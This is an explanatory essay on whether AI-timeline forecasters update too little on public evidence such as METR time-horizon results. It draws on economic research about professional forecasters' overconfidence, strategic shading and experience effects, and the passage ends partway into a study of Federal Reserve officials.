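# Do professional forecasters under-update on public evidence about AI timelines?

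## What it means to update too little

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of capability. It is usually a probability distribution over years, but people most often quote only the median. One forecaster's median is the year by which she gives a 50% chance of reaching that level, and a group's median is the middle of its members' answers. Forecasts differ in the milestone they use. Many people forecast "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), loosely a system that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Others forecast something narrower, such as when an AI company would no longer want human programmers.

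Survey organisers choose AI researchers for their knowledge of the subject, not for a record of accurate prediction. Tournament organisers selected superforecasters for measured accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions. A few individuals and small teams build explicit models of AI progress and publish each revision with their reasons. Much of the theory for judging all these forecasters comes from economics, where forecasting is a profession. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) reports that the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has around 40 contributors each quarter and GDP forecasts going back to 1968.

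AI results have tended to arrive ahead of forecasts, while many published dates for AGI remain decades away and move slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The two groups' median forecasts for the end of the year, on a measure of AI's software ability, were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, a new model reached 3 hours 6 minutes. The same people put AGI, if it comes before 2100 at all, at 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, and judged that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress than occurred.

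That survey uses the time horizon, a measure published by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the AI runs. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. METR also reports a 50% horizon, which is longer for the same system because the required success rate is lower. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, grant that the measure has flaws and still call it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

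### Wrong, slow, or badly weighted

People who complain that forecasters "got AI wrong" may mean any of three things. The simplest is that the forecast did not match the outcome, which anyone can check by comparing the two.

Forecasters under-update when they revise a forecast less than the new evidence warrants, given what they believed before and how reliable the evidence is. The eventual outcome does not show whether they did. A forecaster who keeps predicting AGI in 2050 despite strong evidence for 2035 has under-updated, even if AGI does arrive in 2050. Similarly, a forecast can be wrong by ten years even after being revised by the right amount.

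The remaining complaint is that forecasters give too much weight to private information and too little to public evidence. Public evidence is information open to every forecaster, such as benchmark scores, official statistics and company revenue. Private information is whatever moves one forecaster's estimate but is not common to all, such as her own model, contacts, judgement and experience with the tools. Economists have accused their own profession of this imbalance. If AI forecasters share it, that would help to explain the puzzle, but neither missed forecasts nor small revisions are enough to show that they do.

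The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes model-based timelines, is a clear example of forecasters who made a large error and then revised their forecasts substantially. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by that month. The most bullish member of the team had previously put even odds on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, but now the whole team expected one during 2027. One could argue that they moved too far, since METR's underlying estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3.

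### How far a forecast should move

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer to "how far?" when both the old belief and the new evidence have the shape of a bell curve. The new estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = prior + w × (evidence − prior)

w = (SD of prior)² ÷ [(SD of prior)² + (SD of evidence)²]

"Prior" is the forecaster's earlier central date, "evidence" is the date the new information suggests on its own, and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread (about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one SD of its centre). The weight w on the evidence is larger when the prior is less certain and the evidence is more precise.

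Suppose a forecaster has a prior centered on 2045 with an SD of 10 years, and she sees evidence that points to 2033, also with an SD of 10 years. Then w = 100 ÷ 200, or one half, so she should move half of the twelve-year gap, to 2039. Her SD should also shrink to about 7 years.

Suppose she moves only to 2043. She has moved two years out of twelve, so she has given the evidence a weight of 1/6. That weight would be right if the evidence had an SD of about 22 years, so she has in effect treated the evidence as less than half as precise as it was.

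An outsider who sees only that her forecast moved from 2045 to 2043 cannot tell whether she under-updated, because other forecasters could correctly make the same change. One could have a tighter prior, with an SD of about 4.5 years instead of 10. Another could have private information that points firmly to 2045 (an SD of 5 years), perhaps from watching AI tools fail in her own firm, and combine it correctly with her prior and the public evidence. A third, who thinks benchmark results are a poor guide to the automation of ordinary work, may have good grounds for giving that evidence an SD of 22 years. Whether she does depends on facts about AI and benchmarks that can't be settled by a formula. Any claim that a forecaster under-updated therefore depends on a judgment about how strong the evidence was.

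The strength of AI evidence is hard to state because someone has to turn a measurement into a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for instance, estimated the doubling time of METR's time horizon and the horizon at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AIs. Between one quarter and the next, Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required 80% horizon from three years of human work to one. Starting from a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, with a working year of 2,000 hours and a constant doubling time, the new estimates give mid-2029 and the old ones give mid-2031. This arithmetic leaves out most of the team's model and dates only the automation of coding. Anyone who wants a date for AGI must also guess how much longer everything else would take.

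Evidence should also change a forecast only to the extent that it is surprising. A forecaster who already expected time horizons to double every four months learns little when they do, and her date for AGI should hardly change. The panelists who expected a time horizon of about 3.5 hours by December learned on 8 May that it had nearly reached that level seven months early, and they should have updated on how early it came rather than on the three-hour figure itself.

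### Tests for under-updating

Economists have found ways to test for under-updating by looking for signs of it in a forecaster's own record. These tests don't require knowing how strong each piece of news was.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, built their test on the link between revisions and later errors. The analyst fits a line to many past forecasts:

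outcome − forecast = a + b × (latest revision)

If a forecaster uses her information fully, her revisions don't predict her later errors, and b is zero. If she moves too little, she revises upward on good news but the outcome tends to be higher still, so b is positive. A negative b indicates over-reaction. The size of b can also show how far she falls short. A forecaster who always closes a fraction k of the gap to the rational estimate will have b = (1 − k) ÷ k. The forecaster who stopped at 2043 moved two of the six years she should have, so k is 1/3 and b is 2, which means that for each year she moves her date, she should on average have moved it two more.

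A group's average forecast can appear to update too little even when every member updates correctly. Suppose everyone on a large panel starts from 2045 with an SD of 10, then receives a private signal, also with an SD of 10, about a true date of 2033. Each member correctly moves halfway towards her own signal. The errors in the signals cancel across the panel, so the average forecast is 2039, whereas someone who had seen all the signals would have forecast 2033. Applied to the averages, the test gives a b of 1, though no individual made a mistake. In economic surveys, Bordalo and colleagues found that the average typically under-reacted while the typical individual over-reacted. The errors cancel only when the news is private. When everyone reads the same published number, they share its error and averaging doesn't remove it, so an average that updates too little is evidence that the individuals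 do too.

This test requires many outcomes. Quarterly inflation forecasting provides four a year, but there are none yet for AGI. For AI, an analyst can therefore apply the test only to short-range questions such as benchmark scores, where a few years of surveys yield a few dozen outcomes at best.

A test that uses only a forecaster's revisions avoids that problem. If she can tell that her next revision will probably be towards an earlier date, she should choose an earlier date now. Her revisions to a forecast of the same event should therefore be unpredictable. A forecaster who responds to news too gradually tends to make successive revisions in the same direction. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices.

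An analyst can run this test on AGI dates now if the same people have repeatedly forecast the same milestone under the same definition, but few have. Nordhaus and Durlauf had about 1,200 adjustments to work with in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*. The AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier in April 2026 and November 2026, and that series is far too short to show anything. Even three revisions in a row in the same direction would show little, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four.

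In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a person changes her mind with how much she learns. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in her stated probability, p. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and zero when she is certain. For a rational forecaster, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty, on average. Their example is a bet that two coins will both land heads. The probability starts at 1/4, so uncertainty starts at 3/16, and it falls to zero once the bet is decided. If the first coin is tails, the probability drops to 0 and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability goes to 1/2 and then to 0 or 1, and movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is also 3/16. If someone under-reacts to news, her movement is smaller on average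 than the fall in her uncertainty.

The comparison doesn't require an outside judgement of the evidence, but it does require a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin advise against it unless total movement across the data set is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and runs until it resolves contributes 1/4 on average, so the comparison needs at least a dozen such questions. A question that starts at 10% contributes only 0.09. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series of very small changes can never prove irrationality. A series of median dates is even less useful, because any sequence of point estimates is compatible with rational updating under some process. The forecaster must also have published the spread around those dates, which many AI timelines don't include.

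Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% too much movement on average in the forecasts of more than three thousand people across nearly 300 geopolitical events, so under-updating can't be taken for granted. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers one way to reconcile findings of over-updating and under-updating. In an experiment and in betting and financial markets, people over-reacted to weak news and under-reacted to strong news. A forecaster who followed this pattern might over-react to every product launch and still under-react to two years of steady benchmark gains.

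A single missed forecast proves little in any of these frameworks. Events to which a careful person gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so nobody can tell from one miss alone whether the forecaster had bad luck or bad judgement. Several misses at once may add less evidence than they seem to, because AI measures rise together. Todd, for example, writes that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last or fall back to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. If the two were equally likely, that was a sensible estimate, but it was nearly certain to be wrong in the same direction on many benchmarks, whichever trend held. Ten such misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten independent ones.

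### When the date stays put

Published medians also mislead because the passing of time is itself evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 3.5% chance of arriving each year until it does. The chance that it is still absent after n years is 0.965 to the power n, which falls below one half in the twentieth year, so her median is always about 20 years away. In 2023 she says 2043. If AGI does not arrive and she learns nothing else, she says 2044 in 2024 and 2046 in 2026, though her yearly estimate has not changed. If she instead repeated 2043 in 2026, she would have raised her yearly chance from 3.5% to about 4%, even though a reader might call her stubborn.

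How fast the median should move depends on the shape of the forecaster's probability distribution. The bell curve around 2045 puts most of its probability far ahead, so quiet years in the 2020s should change it little. Between 2026 and 2029, its median should become only about four months later. Actual forecasts probably lie between these extremes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median dates for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of AGI were 2039, 2050 and 2065, on the condition that AGI comes before 2100. If those medians described one person's belief, they would imply a yearly chance of about 2% at first and nearly 5% after 2050. Three years without AGI or other relevant news should then make the 50% date almost a year and a half later. An expert with that belief who still answered 2050 in 2029 would in effect have made a modest revision towards earlier dates.

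## How economic forecasters weigh public news

Much of the evidence that professionals neglect public information comes from the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run since 1990. Its contributors work for banks, other financial firms, consultancies and large non-financial companies. They forecast output, prices, unemployment, housing starts, interest rates and several kinds of spending for the current quarter and each of the next four. They are anonymous, but each has an identification number, so researchers can follow one person's forecasts over time. The median contributor takes part for about 16 quarters.

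In May, a contributor forecasts several quarters, including the second quarter of this year and the first quarter of next year. In August she forecasts the first quarter of next year again, so researchers can see how she revised her forecast for the same quarter. By then the government has published a figure for the second quarter, and researchers can subtract her May forecast from it to measure her surprise. She can hardly have missed the figure, because the organisers print the latest data beside the blanks on the form, as *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) points out. The paper notes that other professional surveys also supply the latest data, but ask only about a longer fixed horizon or a calendar year, so researchers cannot track successive forecasts of one quarter.

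A panel of people forecasting AI progress offers much less data than a panel of economic forecasters. To measure how much each new benchmark result surprised each member, an analyst would need, in every round, that member's earlier forecast of the same result.

### Individuals and averages

Bordalo and colleagues ran the error-and-revision test on 16 economic and financial variables. They used 20 series from this survey and Blue Chip, a similar survey of major financial institutions that publishes its panelists' names. For nominal GDP three quarters ahead, the coefficient for the average forecast was 0.48, so when the panel raised its average by one point, it typically should have raised it by about half a point more. For individuals the coefficient was −0.26, so when a forecaster revised a forecast, about a quarter of the revision was typically excessive.

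The average forecast under-reacted in 14 of the 20 series, and the result was statistically significant in 8 of those. Individual forecasters over-reacted in 17, significantly in 13, once the researchers allowed for some forecasters being habitually gloomy or cheerful. However, individuals under-reacted when they forecast unemployment and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills. The average forecast showed almost no under-reaction for long-term interest rates, and it over-reacted for federal government spending.

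Bordalo and colleagues attribute the individual pattern to a tendency to exaggerate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely, which should cause over-reaction to all kinds of news. But a revision combines everything a forecaster learned in three months, so someone who over-reacts to her private hunches and neglects official data can have the same negative coefficient as someone who over-reacts to both.

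### Two readings of last quarter's consensus

To separate the two, Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, added a public signal to the test:

outcome − forecast = a + b₁ × (latest revision) + b₂ × (public signal − own previous forecast)

The public signal is the panel's average forecast from the previous quarter, usually called the consensus. Forecasters see it only after everyone has submitted, so it is new to all of them in the next round. If b₂ is positive, outcomes tend to be closer to the consensus than forecasters' revised forecasts are.

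The estimate of b₂ was positive in all 15 series, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93 for forecasts three quarters ahead and from 0.39 to 0.80 for two quarters ahead. The estimate of b₁ was mostly negative, and more so than in the simpler test, because that test had averaged two opposite errors. The table gives some of the three-quarter results, with positive numbers for under-reaction and negative numbers for over-reaction.

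| Series | Average forecast, all news (Bordalo and colleagues) | Individuals, all news (Bordalo and colleagues) | Individuals, revision (b₁, Gemmi and Valchev) | Individuals, consensus (b₂, Gemmi and Valchev) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.48 | −0.26 | −0.54 | 0.75 |
| Real GDP | 0.45 | −0.23 | −0.34 | 0.57 |
| GDP price index | 1.21 | −0.07 | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
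| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.01 | −0.18 | −0.47 | 0.76 |

Unemployment and the three-month rate are exceptions again, since b₁ is close to zero for both. At two quarters, b₁ is also too close to zero to indicate over-reaction in forecasts of industrial production, housing starts and private investment.

Gemmi and Valchev show that b₂ is positive whenever a forecaster gives the public signal too little weight relative to her private one. She could give the public signal exactly the weight it deserves and still have a positive b₂ because she gives her private signal too much weight. A b₂ of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that forecasters ignored three-quarters of the public news.

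The measured under-reaction also depends on which public signal is used. When Gemmi and Valchev replaced the consensus forecast with the latest official figure for the variable, they found a smaller under-reaction overall and none for consumer prices or unemployment. Their evidence that forecasters neglect their peers' views is therefore stronger than their evidence that forecasters neglect government statistics.

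Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, studied the same consensus and reached the opposite conclusion. They examined forecasts of inflation one year ahead between 1970 and 2020, and found that forecasts tended to be too high when the previous quarter's consensus was high. They interpret the coefficient of −0.19 as over-reaction. They also tested other public signals, taking most of them from the European Central Bank's list of useful inflation indicators to avoid cherry-picking. Forecasters over-reacted to the latest inflation figure but under-reacted to changes in the exchange rate, the unemployment rate and one survey of households' expectations.

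Their results also depend on the variable and the horizon. For inflation two quarters ahead, the coefficient on the consensus is positive, at 0.11, instead of negative. For real GDP, it is 0.20 over the whole period (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and −0.58 after 1992. In the European Central Bank's survey, individual forecasters under-reacted to news in general when forecasting GDP.

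The two studies disagree about whether forecasters over-react or under-react to the same consensus. Gemmi and Valchev attribute the disagreement to Broer and Kohlhas's method, which relates forecast errors to the level of the consensus and leaves out where each forecaster stood before seeing it. When Gemmi and Valchev measured the consensus as a distance from each forecaster's previous forecast, the coefficient turned positive for every variable. Broer and Kohlhas say that they did not set out to estimate the weight on any one signal. Their test shows only whether public information predicts errors.

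Both findings can hold at once, because a panel can rely too heavily on its shared view while its members' forecasts stay too far apart. Suppose two forecasters expected inflation of 5% and 7%, so the consensus was 6%. They revise to 5.3% and 6.7%, and inflation turns out to be 5.5%. Their average was still 6%, half a point too high in a quarter when the consensus was high, which is the over-reaction that Broer and Kohlhas measured. But the lower forecast was 0.2 points too low and the higher one was 1.2 points too high. Allowing for the pair's average error, each forecaster should have moved further towards the other, which is the under-reaction that Gemmi and Valchev found.

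Broer and Kohlhas changed the emphasis of their work before publication. In 2018, Bordalo and colleagues cited a working-paper version as a study of how overconfidence drives over-reaction in forecasts of GDP and inflation. In the 2024 journal article, the central puzzle is the mixture of over- and under-reaction to public signals, which Broer and Kohlhas argue ordinary overconfidence can't produce.

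### Splitting a revision into its parts

Adam and colleagues came closest to observing what each forecaster learned. For 14 variables, they measured public news as the gap between each newly published figure and the forecaster's prediction of it. They then estimated how much of each forecast revision came from this news and how much from the forecaster's earlier forecast, and called the rest the residual.

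All three parts predicted later errors. Forecasters stuck too closely to their earlier forecasts for every variable, at one, two and three quarters ahead. They over-reacted to the residual for the great majority of variables and horizons. They mostly under-reacted to public news, but over-reacted to it for a number of variables. This under-reaction is the least consistent of the three findings, though it matters most for the argument about AI timelines.

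The researchers also split the residual into the part that the whole panel shared in a given quarter and the part specific to each forecaster. Forecasters reacted too weakly to the shared part and too strongly to their own. Errors fell for nearly every variable when the researchers recalculated the forecasts using only the shared part, and rose when they used only the individual part. Most of the difference between one forecaster's revision and her colleagues' was noise that she treated as information.

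### How overconfidence crowds out public news

Adam and colleagues attribute all of this to forecasters overestimating the accuracy of their private information. Suppose a forecaster expects inflation of 2%. A public signal then points to 3%, and a private signal, perhaps from her own model, points to 1%. If the three estimates are equally reliable and their errors are independent, she should weight them equally and keep her forecast at 2%.

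The right weights are proportional to 1 ÷ (standard deviation)². If she thinks the private signal has half its true standard deviation, she gives it four times the weight of each of the others. It gets 4/6, the public signal and her earlier view get 1/6 each, and she reports 1.5%. Even if she judged the public signal's reliability correctly, it gets half the weight it should because she overrated the private signal.

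This example is at the mild end of what Adam and colleagues estimate. They fitted a model of this kind to the survey and found that forecasters understated the standard deviation of the noise in their private information by a factor of between 2 and 5 for most variables. With a factor of 5, the private signal in the example would get 25/27 of the weight, and she would report about 1.1%. Those estimates depend on the model, in which this is the only mistake forecasters can make. The model reproduces most of the survey patterns well, but it implies more individual over-reaction than the data show, and its designers don't rule out other explanations.

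In the example, she also gives too little weight to her earlier view, which is the reverse of the anchoring in the data. Anchoring appears in the next round, because her starting point is now the 1.5% she has just reported, and she overrates that too. Let each original signal count as one unit of reliability, where reliability means one divided by the variance of the errors. She thinks her 1.5% is worth 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 units. With her lopsided weights, the variance of its error is really

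(1/6)² + (1/6)² + (4/6)² = 1/2

so it is worth only 2 units. With equal weights it would have been worth 3.

Now a new public signal and a new private signal arrive, each as reliable as before. She weights her old forecast, the public signal and the private signal in the ratio 6 : 1 : 4, when the right ratio is 2 : 1 : 1. Because of her past overconfidence, she gives her old forecast 55% of the weight instead of 50%, even though she never set out to defend it. The public signal gets 9% instead of 25%. If the public signal is again 3% and the private one is 1.5%, she moves to about 1.6%, when she should have moved to nearly 1.9%.

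In the example, the quantity being forecast stays fixed. Adam and colleagues prove a similar result for a quantity that drifts over time, which makes old evidence gradually less useful.

To explain why forecasters over-react to some public signals and under-react to others, Broer and Kohlhas also assume that a forecaster thinks her information is better than other people's. Most public numbers, such as prices or a consensus forecast, partly reflect what other people know. If she thinks others know little, she will consider the number noisy and discount it. But she will also expect it to respond sluggishly to real changes, so when it moves she will infer that something large has happened. The first effect is stronger when the signal is imprecise, so she under-reacts, and the second is stronger when it is precise, so she over-reacts. In the inflation data, forecasters did over-react more to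 the more precise signals.

Some direct evidence supports this assumption, though little of it comes from professional forecasters. Using a survey of company managers in New Zealand, Broer and Kohlhas calculate that the managers thought their own inflation forecasts were about 45% more accurate than other managers'.

### Standing out on purpose

Gemmi and Valchev think the forecasters may know better than their forecasts suggest. Many contributors sell economic advice, and a consultant who is right when everyone else is wrong gains more than one who is right along with the crowd. In their model, each forecaster chooses her report to make the following as small as possible, on average:

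(report − outcome)² − λ × (report − average report)²

If λ is zero, a forecaster reports what she believes. If λ is between 0 and 1, she gives up some accuracy to differ from other forecasters. Since everyone sees the public signal, it moves all their reports in the same direction, and the easiest way for her to differ is to give it less weight.

The three signals from the earlier example show how hard this is to distinguish from overconfidence. Suppose λ is 3/4 and all forecasters start from 2%. A forecaster with perfectly accurate beliefs thinks inflation will be 2%. She expects the average report to be about 2.2%, because her rivals have also seen the public signal of 3%. Her best response is to shade her report away from theirs, to 1.5%. The implied weights are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the overconfident forecaster's. Gemmi and Valchev's estimates of λ average roughly 0.7 across the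 variables, so 3/4 is not extreme.

If they are right, forecasters' survey answers don't accurately reflect their beliefs. They estimate that forecasters actually disagree 20% to 80% less than their published answers suggest. The distortion also makes the published average more accurate than an average of honest beliefs would be, because averaging cancels the exaggerated errors in forecasters' private information while combining the information itself.

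Gemmi and Valchev argue that the incentive to win clients by standing out can affect this survey even though contributors are anonymous, because they don't prepare a special forecast for it. They cite questionnaires the European Central Bank sent to forecasters in its own anonymous survey. More than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they submitted the latest forecast they already had. If forecasters shade their forecasts for clients, their survey responses would be shaded too.

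### Which predictions separate the two

If forecasters adjust their reported forecasts for business reasons, forecasters without competitors should not show the bias. Gemmi and Valchev therefore ran their test on the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, which the Fed uses internally and releases only after five years. For most variables, they found neither over-reaction to news nor neglect of the consensus. For nominal GDP, b₂ was −0.03, compared with 0.75 for the professional forecasters.

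This is the best evidence for the strategic account, but it has weaknesses. Gemmi and Valchev name government spending as the only exception, yet their estimates also show a b₂ of 1.11 for consumer prices, larger than the professionals' 0.68. The estimates are imprecise because there is only one forecast per quarter. For real GDP, b₂ was 0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, so an effect nearly as large as the professionals' 0.57 is hard to exclude. Several economists at the Fed also produce each forecast together, which would reduce the effect of any one person's overconfidence as well as remove the incentive to stand out.

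Broer and Kohlhas's results are evidence against the idea that competition for clients causes over-reaction. If it did, one would expect forecasters at a manufacturer to over-react less than those at a bank. But contributors from financial firms and from other companies over-reacted almost identically, with coefficients of −0.377 and −0.379.

The strategic account also implies that forecasters will neglect the consensus more than other public signals, because the consensus is the best guide to what their rivals will say. Gemmi and Valchev found this pattern. However, a forecaster who thinks poorly of her rivals' information would also discount the consensus more than official data, so the finding doesn't rule out the kind of overconfidence that Broer and Kohlhas propose.

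Forecasters' statements about their own uncertainty are better evidence of whether they are overconfident or strategic. An overconfident forecaster should give ranges that are too narrow, whereas a strategic one has no particular reason to. Contributors to the US survey also give probabilities for different rates of inflation, which Broer and Kohlhas used to calculate each person's 95% range. Inflation fell inside that range only 72% to 85% of the time, depending on the method. Strategy could still explain some of the shortfall, because a range of honest width will miss more often if the forecaster deliberately centres it away from their true estimate.

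Anchoring is further evidence for overconfidence. If all forecasters start from the same view, the strategic account implies that they should move too far from it, because they share it. Adam and colleagues found that forecasters moved too little from their own earlier forecasts. Gemmi and Valchev can partly explain this by assuming that forecasters have lasting differences of opinion about the long-run average, so that keeping their old views helps them stand out.

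The most direct way to test whether incentives cause the bias is to see whether it changes when they do. Chen and Jiang (2006), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, did this with stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings. On average, analysts gave too much weight to private information. They did so more when their forecast was more favourable than the consensus, and less, or not at all, when it was less favourable. The misweighting was also greater when analysts had more to gain from it or less to lose. Simple overconfidence doesn't explain why an analyst would trust her private information more when it is good news for the company, and Chen and Jiang concluded that incentives mattered more than psychology. But stock analysts have reasons to please the companies they cover that GDP forecasters don't have. The study therefore shows that incentives can distort how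 forecasters weigh information, but not that they do so in the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

The Fed comparison and the evidence on stock analysts suggest that incentives affect how forecasters weigh public news, and the narrow ranges and anchoring suggest that overconfidence does too. Both could be at work, and no study here measures how much each contributes.

### What the residual contains

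In these studies, "private information" partly means whatever the researchers could not observe. Adam and colleagues use 14 published figures and the forecaster's earlier forecast to explain each revision, and the residual is the part left unexplained. That part could come from a change to the forecaster's model, a conversation with a client or an unusual reading of a figure that everyone saw. It could also come from public news outside the 14 figures, such as a speech by a central banker.

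Adam and colleagues argue that public news outside their list of 14 figures plays a small part, because a handful of common forces drive most economic series and the 14 figures should capture them. They also got similar results when they counted news about the consensus as public. They split the residual into an individual part and a shared part. The individual part supports their argument, since news that reached everyone would not differ so much between forecasters. The shared part is more ambiguous, because their test would give the same result whether the whole panel reacted too slowly to public news missing from the list or each forecaster held only part of the truth. Gemmi and Valchev use "private" just as loosely, for anything that makes one forecaster's information differ from the rest, and they say explicitly that it need not be inside information.

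None of this measures personal experience. The researchers know each contributor's identification number and forecasts, but not what she has lived through. The residual would also reveal little about it. A forecaster who remembers years of high inflation brings that memory to every forecast, so its effect would appear mostly in her earlier forecast, or in a habit of forecasting too high, and hardly at all in what changed since last quarter.

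## Personal experience against the public record

A forecaster's year of birth indicates some of what she has lived through. Anyone forecasting US inflation can look up a price index going back to the nineteenth century, but only some forecasters were adults in the 1970s, when prices rose fast. If forecasters relied on the index alone, those who lived through the 1970s would forecast no differently from younger ones.

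In *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, Malmendier and Nagel (2012) used a long-running survey of American households and found that younger and older people forecast inflation differently. They propose that people give extra weight to inflation they have lived through. Young people have fewer years of experience to draw on, so each new surprise should change their expectations more than it changes older people's.

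### A model of learning from one's own lifetime

In Malmendier and Nagel's model, each person thinks of inflation in terms of an average level and a tendency to persist:

next quarter's inflation = α + φ × this quarter's inflation + surprise

The closer φ is to 1, the longer a burst of inflation lasts. The average level is α ÷ (1 − φ). Nobody knows α and φ, so people estimate them from the inflation they have seen and adjust the estimates every quarter. How far they adjust depends on a quantity called the gain:

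gain = θ ÷ age in quarters

The number θ is the same for everyone, and Malmendier and Nagel estimated it at 3.044. Suppose, for simplicity, that someone tracks only the average level of inflation. She thinks it is 3%, and this quarter inflation is 7%. At 25 she has a gain of about 3%, so she raises her estimate by 0.12 percentage points. At 50 she would raise it by 0.06. These small changes add up over several years of high inflation, and they add up faster for the young.

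θ also determines how quickly old experiences fade. If it were 1, every quarter since birth would count equally. With a higher value, recent quarters count for more. The share of the total weight that falls on events more than d years ago is roughly

((age − d) ÷ age) to the power θ

When θ is 3.044, the last ten years carry about 71% of the weight for a 30-year-old, 49% for a 50-year-old and 37% for a 70-year-old. The 50-year-old gives inflation at age 25 about one-fourth as much weight as inflation last quarter.

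The model doesn't require people to ignore everything that happened before they were born. Their stated expectation is a mixture:

expectation = β × forecast from own lifetime + (1 − β) × common forecast

The common forecast represents the information available to everyone in that quarter, such as the full price history or newspaper reports of professional forecasters' views. Malmendier and Nagel didn't have to observe it because they compared people of different ages in the same quarter, and anything that affects all ages equally drops out of that comparison. If everyone learned from the same record in the same way, β would be zero.

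### What 57 years of households expected

The survey, now run by the University of Michigan, asks Americans how much they expect prices to change over the next year. Malmendier and Nagel used the answers from 1953 to 2009, with some gaps. They averaged the answers of people aged 25 to 74 by birth year, which gave them 8,215 averages. They used inflation data back to 1872 to cover the childhoods of the oldest respondents.

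The estimate of β was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08. When the inflation two age groups have lived through implies forecasts one percentage point apart, their actual expectations tend to differ by about two-thirds of a point. Around 1980, people under 40 expected more inflation than those over 60, by almost 3 points at the widest. The younger group had known mostly the inflation of the 1970s, while the older group also remembered the calmer 1950s and 1960s. The gap faded only slowly, after many years of moderate inflation.

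Differences in what the old and the young buy, and therefore in the inflation they face, don't seem to explain the result. It changed little when Malmendier and Nagel controlled for a price index based on what elderly people buy, and separately for petrol prices. When they replaced the unobserved common forecast with the latest one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the estimate of β was 0.66.

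A high β doesn't by itself mean that people forecast badly, because old data deserve less weight when the economy has changed. Malmendier and Nagel calculate that both households and professional forecasters discounted old inflation data much less than the changes in inflation's behaviour warranted, so someone who ignores the 1920s may be right to do so. The disagreement between age groups is the evidence of a mistake. A person's date of birth contains no information about next year's prices, so a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old who read the same index in the same way should expect the same inflation. As with the tests on a forecaster's own revisions, a researcher can detect the problem without knowing the correct forecast.

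Learning from experience can lead people to update too much as well as too little. A young person who learns this way over-reacts to recent surprises, compared with someone who weighs the whole record evenly. The slow updating appears in the population as a whole. Averaged over all ages, the model behaves much like a rule with a fixed gain of 0.018 per quarter. If inflation moved permanently to a new level, people following that rule would take about nine and a half years to move their estimate of average inflation halfway there.

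Malmendier's later review of this research, *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise* (2021), describes such effects as long-lasting, strongest for recent events and narrow in scope. For example, people who lost money in shares become wary of shares but not necessarily of bonds. She attributes these effects to physical changes in the brain with use. Repeated or emotionally charged events strengthen connections between neurons, but reading a statistic may not. If she is right, knowledge offers limited protection against these effects. Her example is John Barry, who wrote a well-known book about the 1918 influenza and had fully expected another pandemic at some point. He said that when one came, "having it hit you is something quite different".

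### Central bankers with the same briefing

Households may not know the inflation record, so a better test is whether the effect also appears in people who do, such as the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In 2014 the *New York Times* pointed out that inflation had averaged 3.8% over the adult life of Charles Plosser, a member who favoured tighter policy, and 2.5% over that of Narayana Kocherlakota, the youngest member and a leading advocate of looser policy.

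In *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2020) used each FOMC member's year of birth to calculate the forecast implied by the inflation that member had lived through. They kept the value of θ from the household survey instead of fitting a new one to the central bankers, which made an accidental pattern less likely. They then looked at the inflation forecasts that members submitted twice a year for reports to Congress, using a sample of 26 meetings from 1992 to 2004. Individual forecasts become available only after ten years.

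Before submitting, every member could read the forecast of the Federal Reserve's staff, and could revise after hearing colleagues' views. Within the committee the staff forecast was common to all and so played the part of public evidence, and because several people produce it, it is less likely to reflect one person's past. The test was

member's forecast − staff forecast = a + w × (lifetime forecast − staff forecast)

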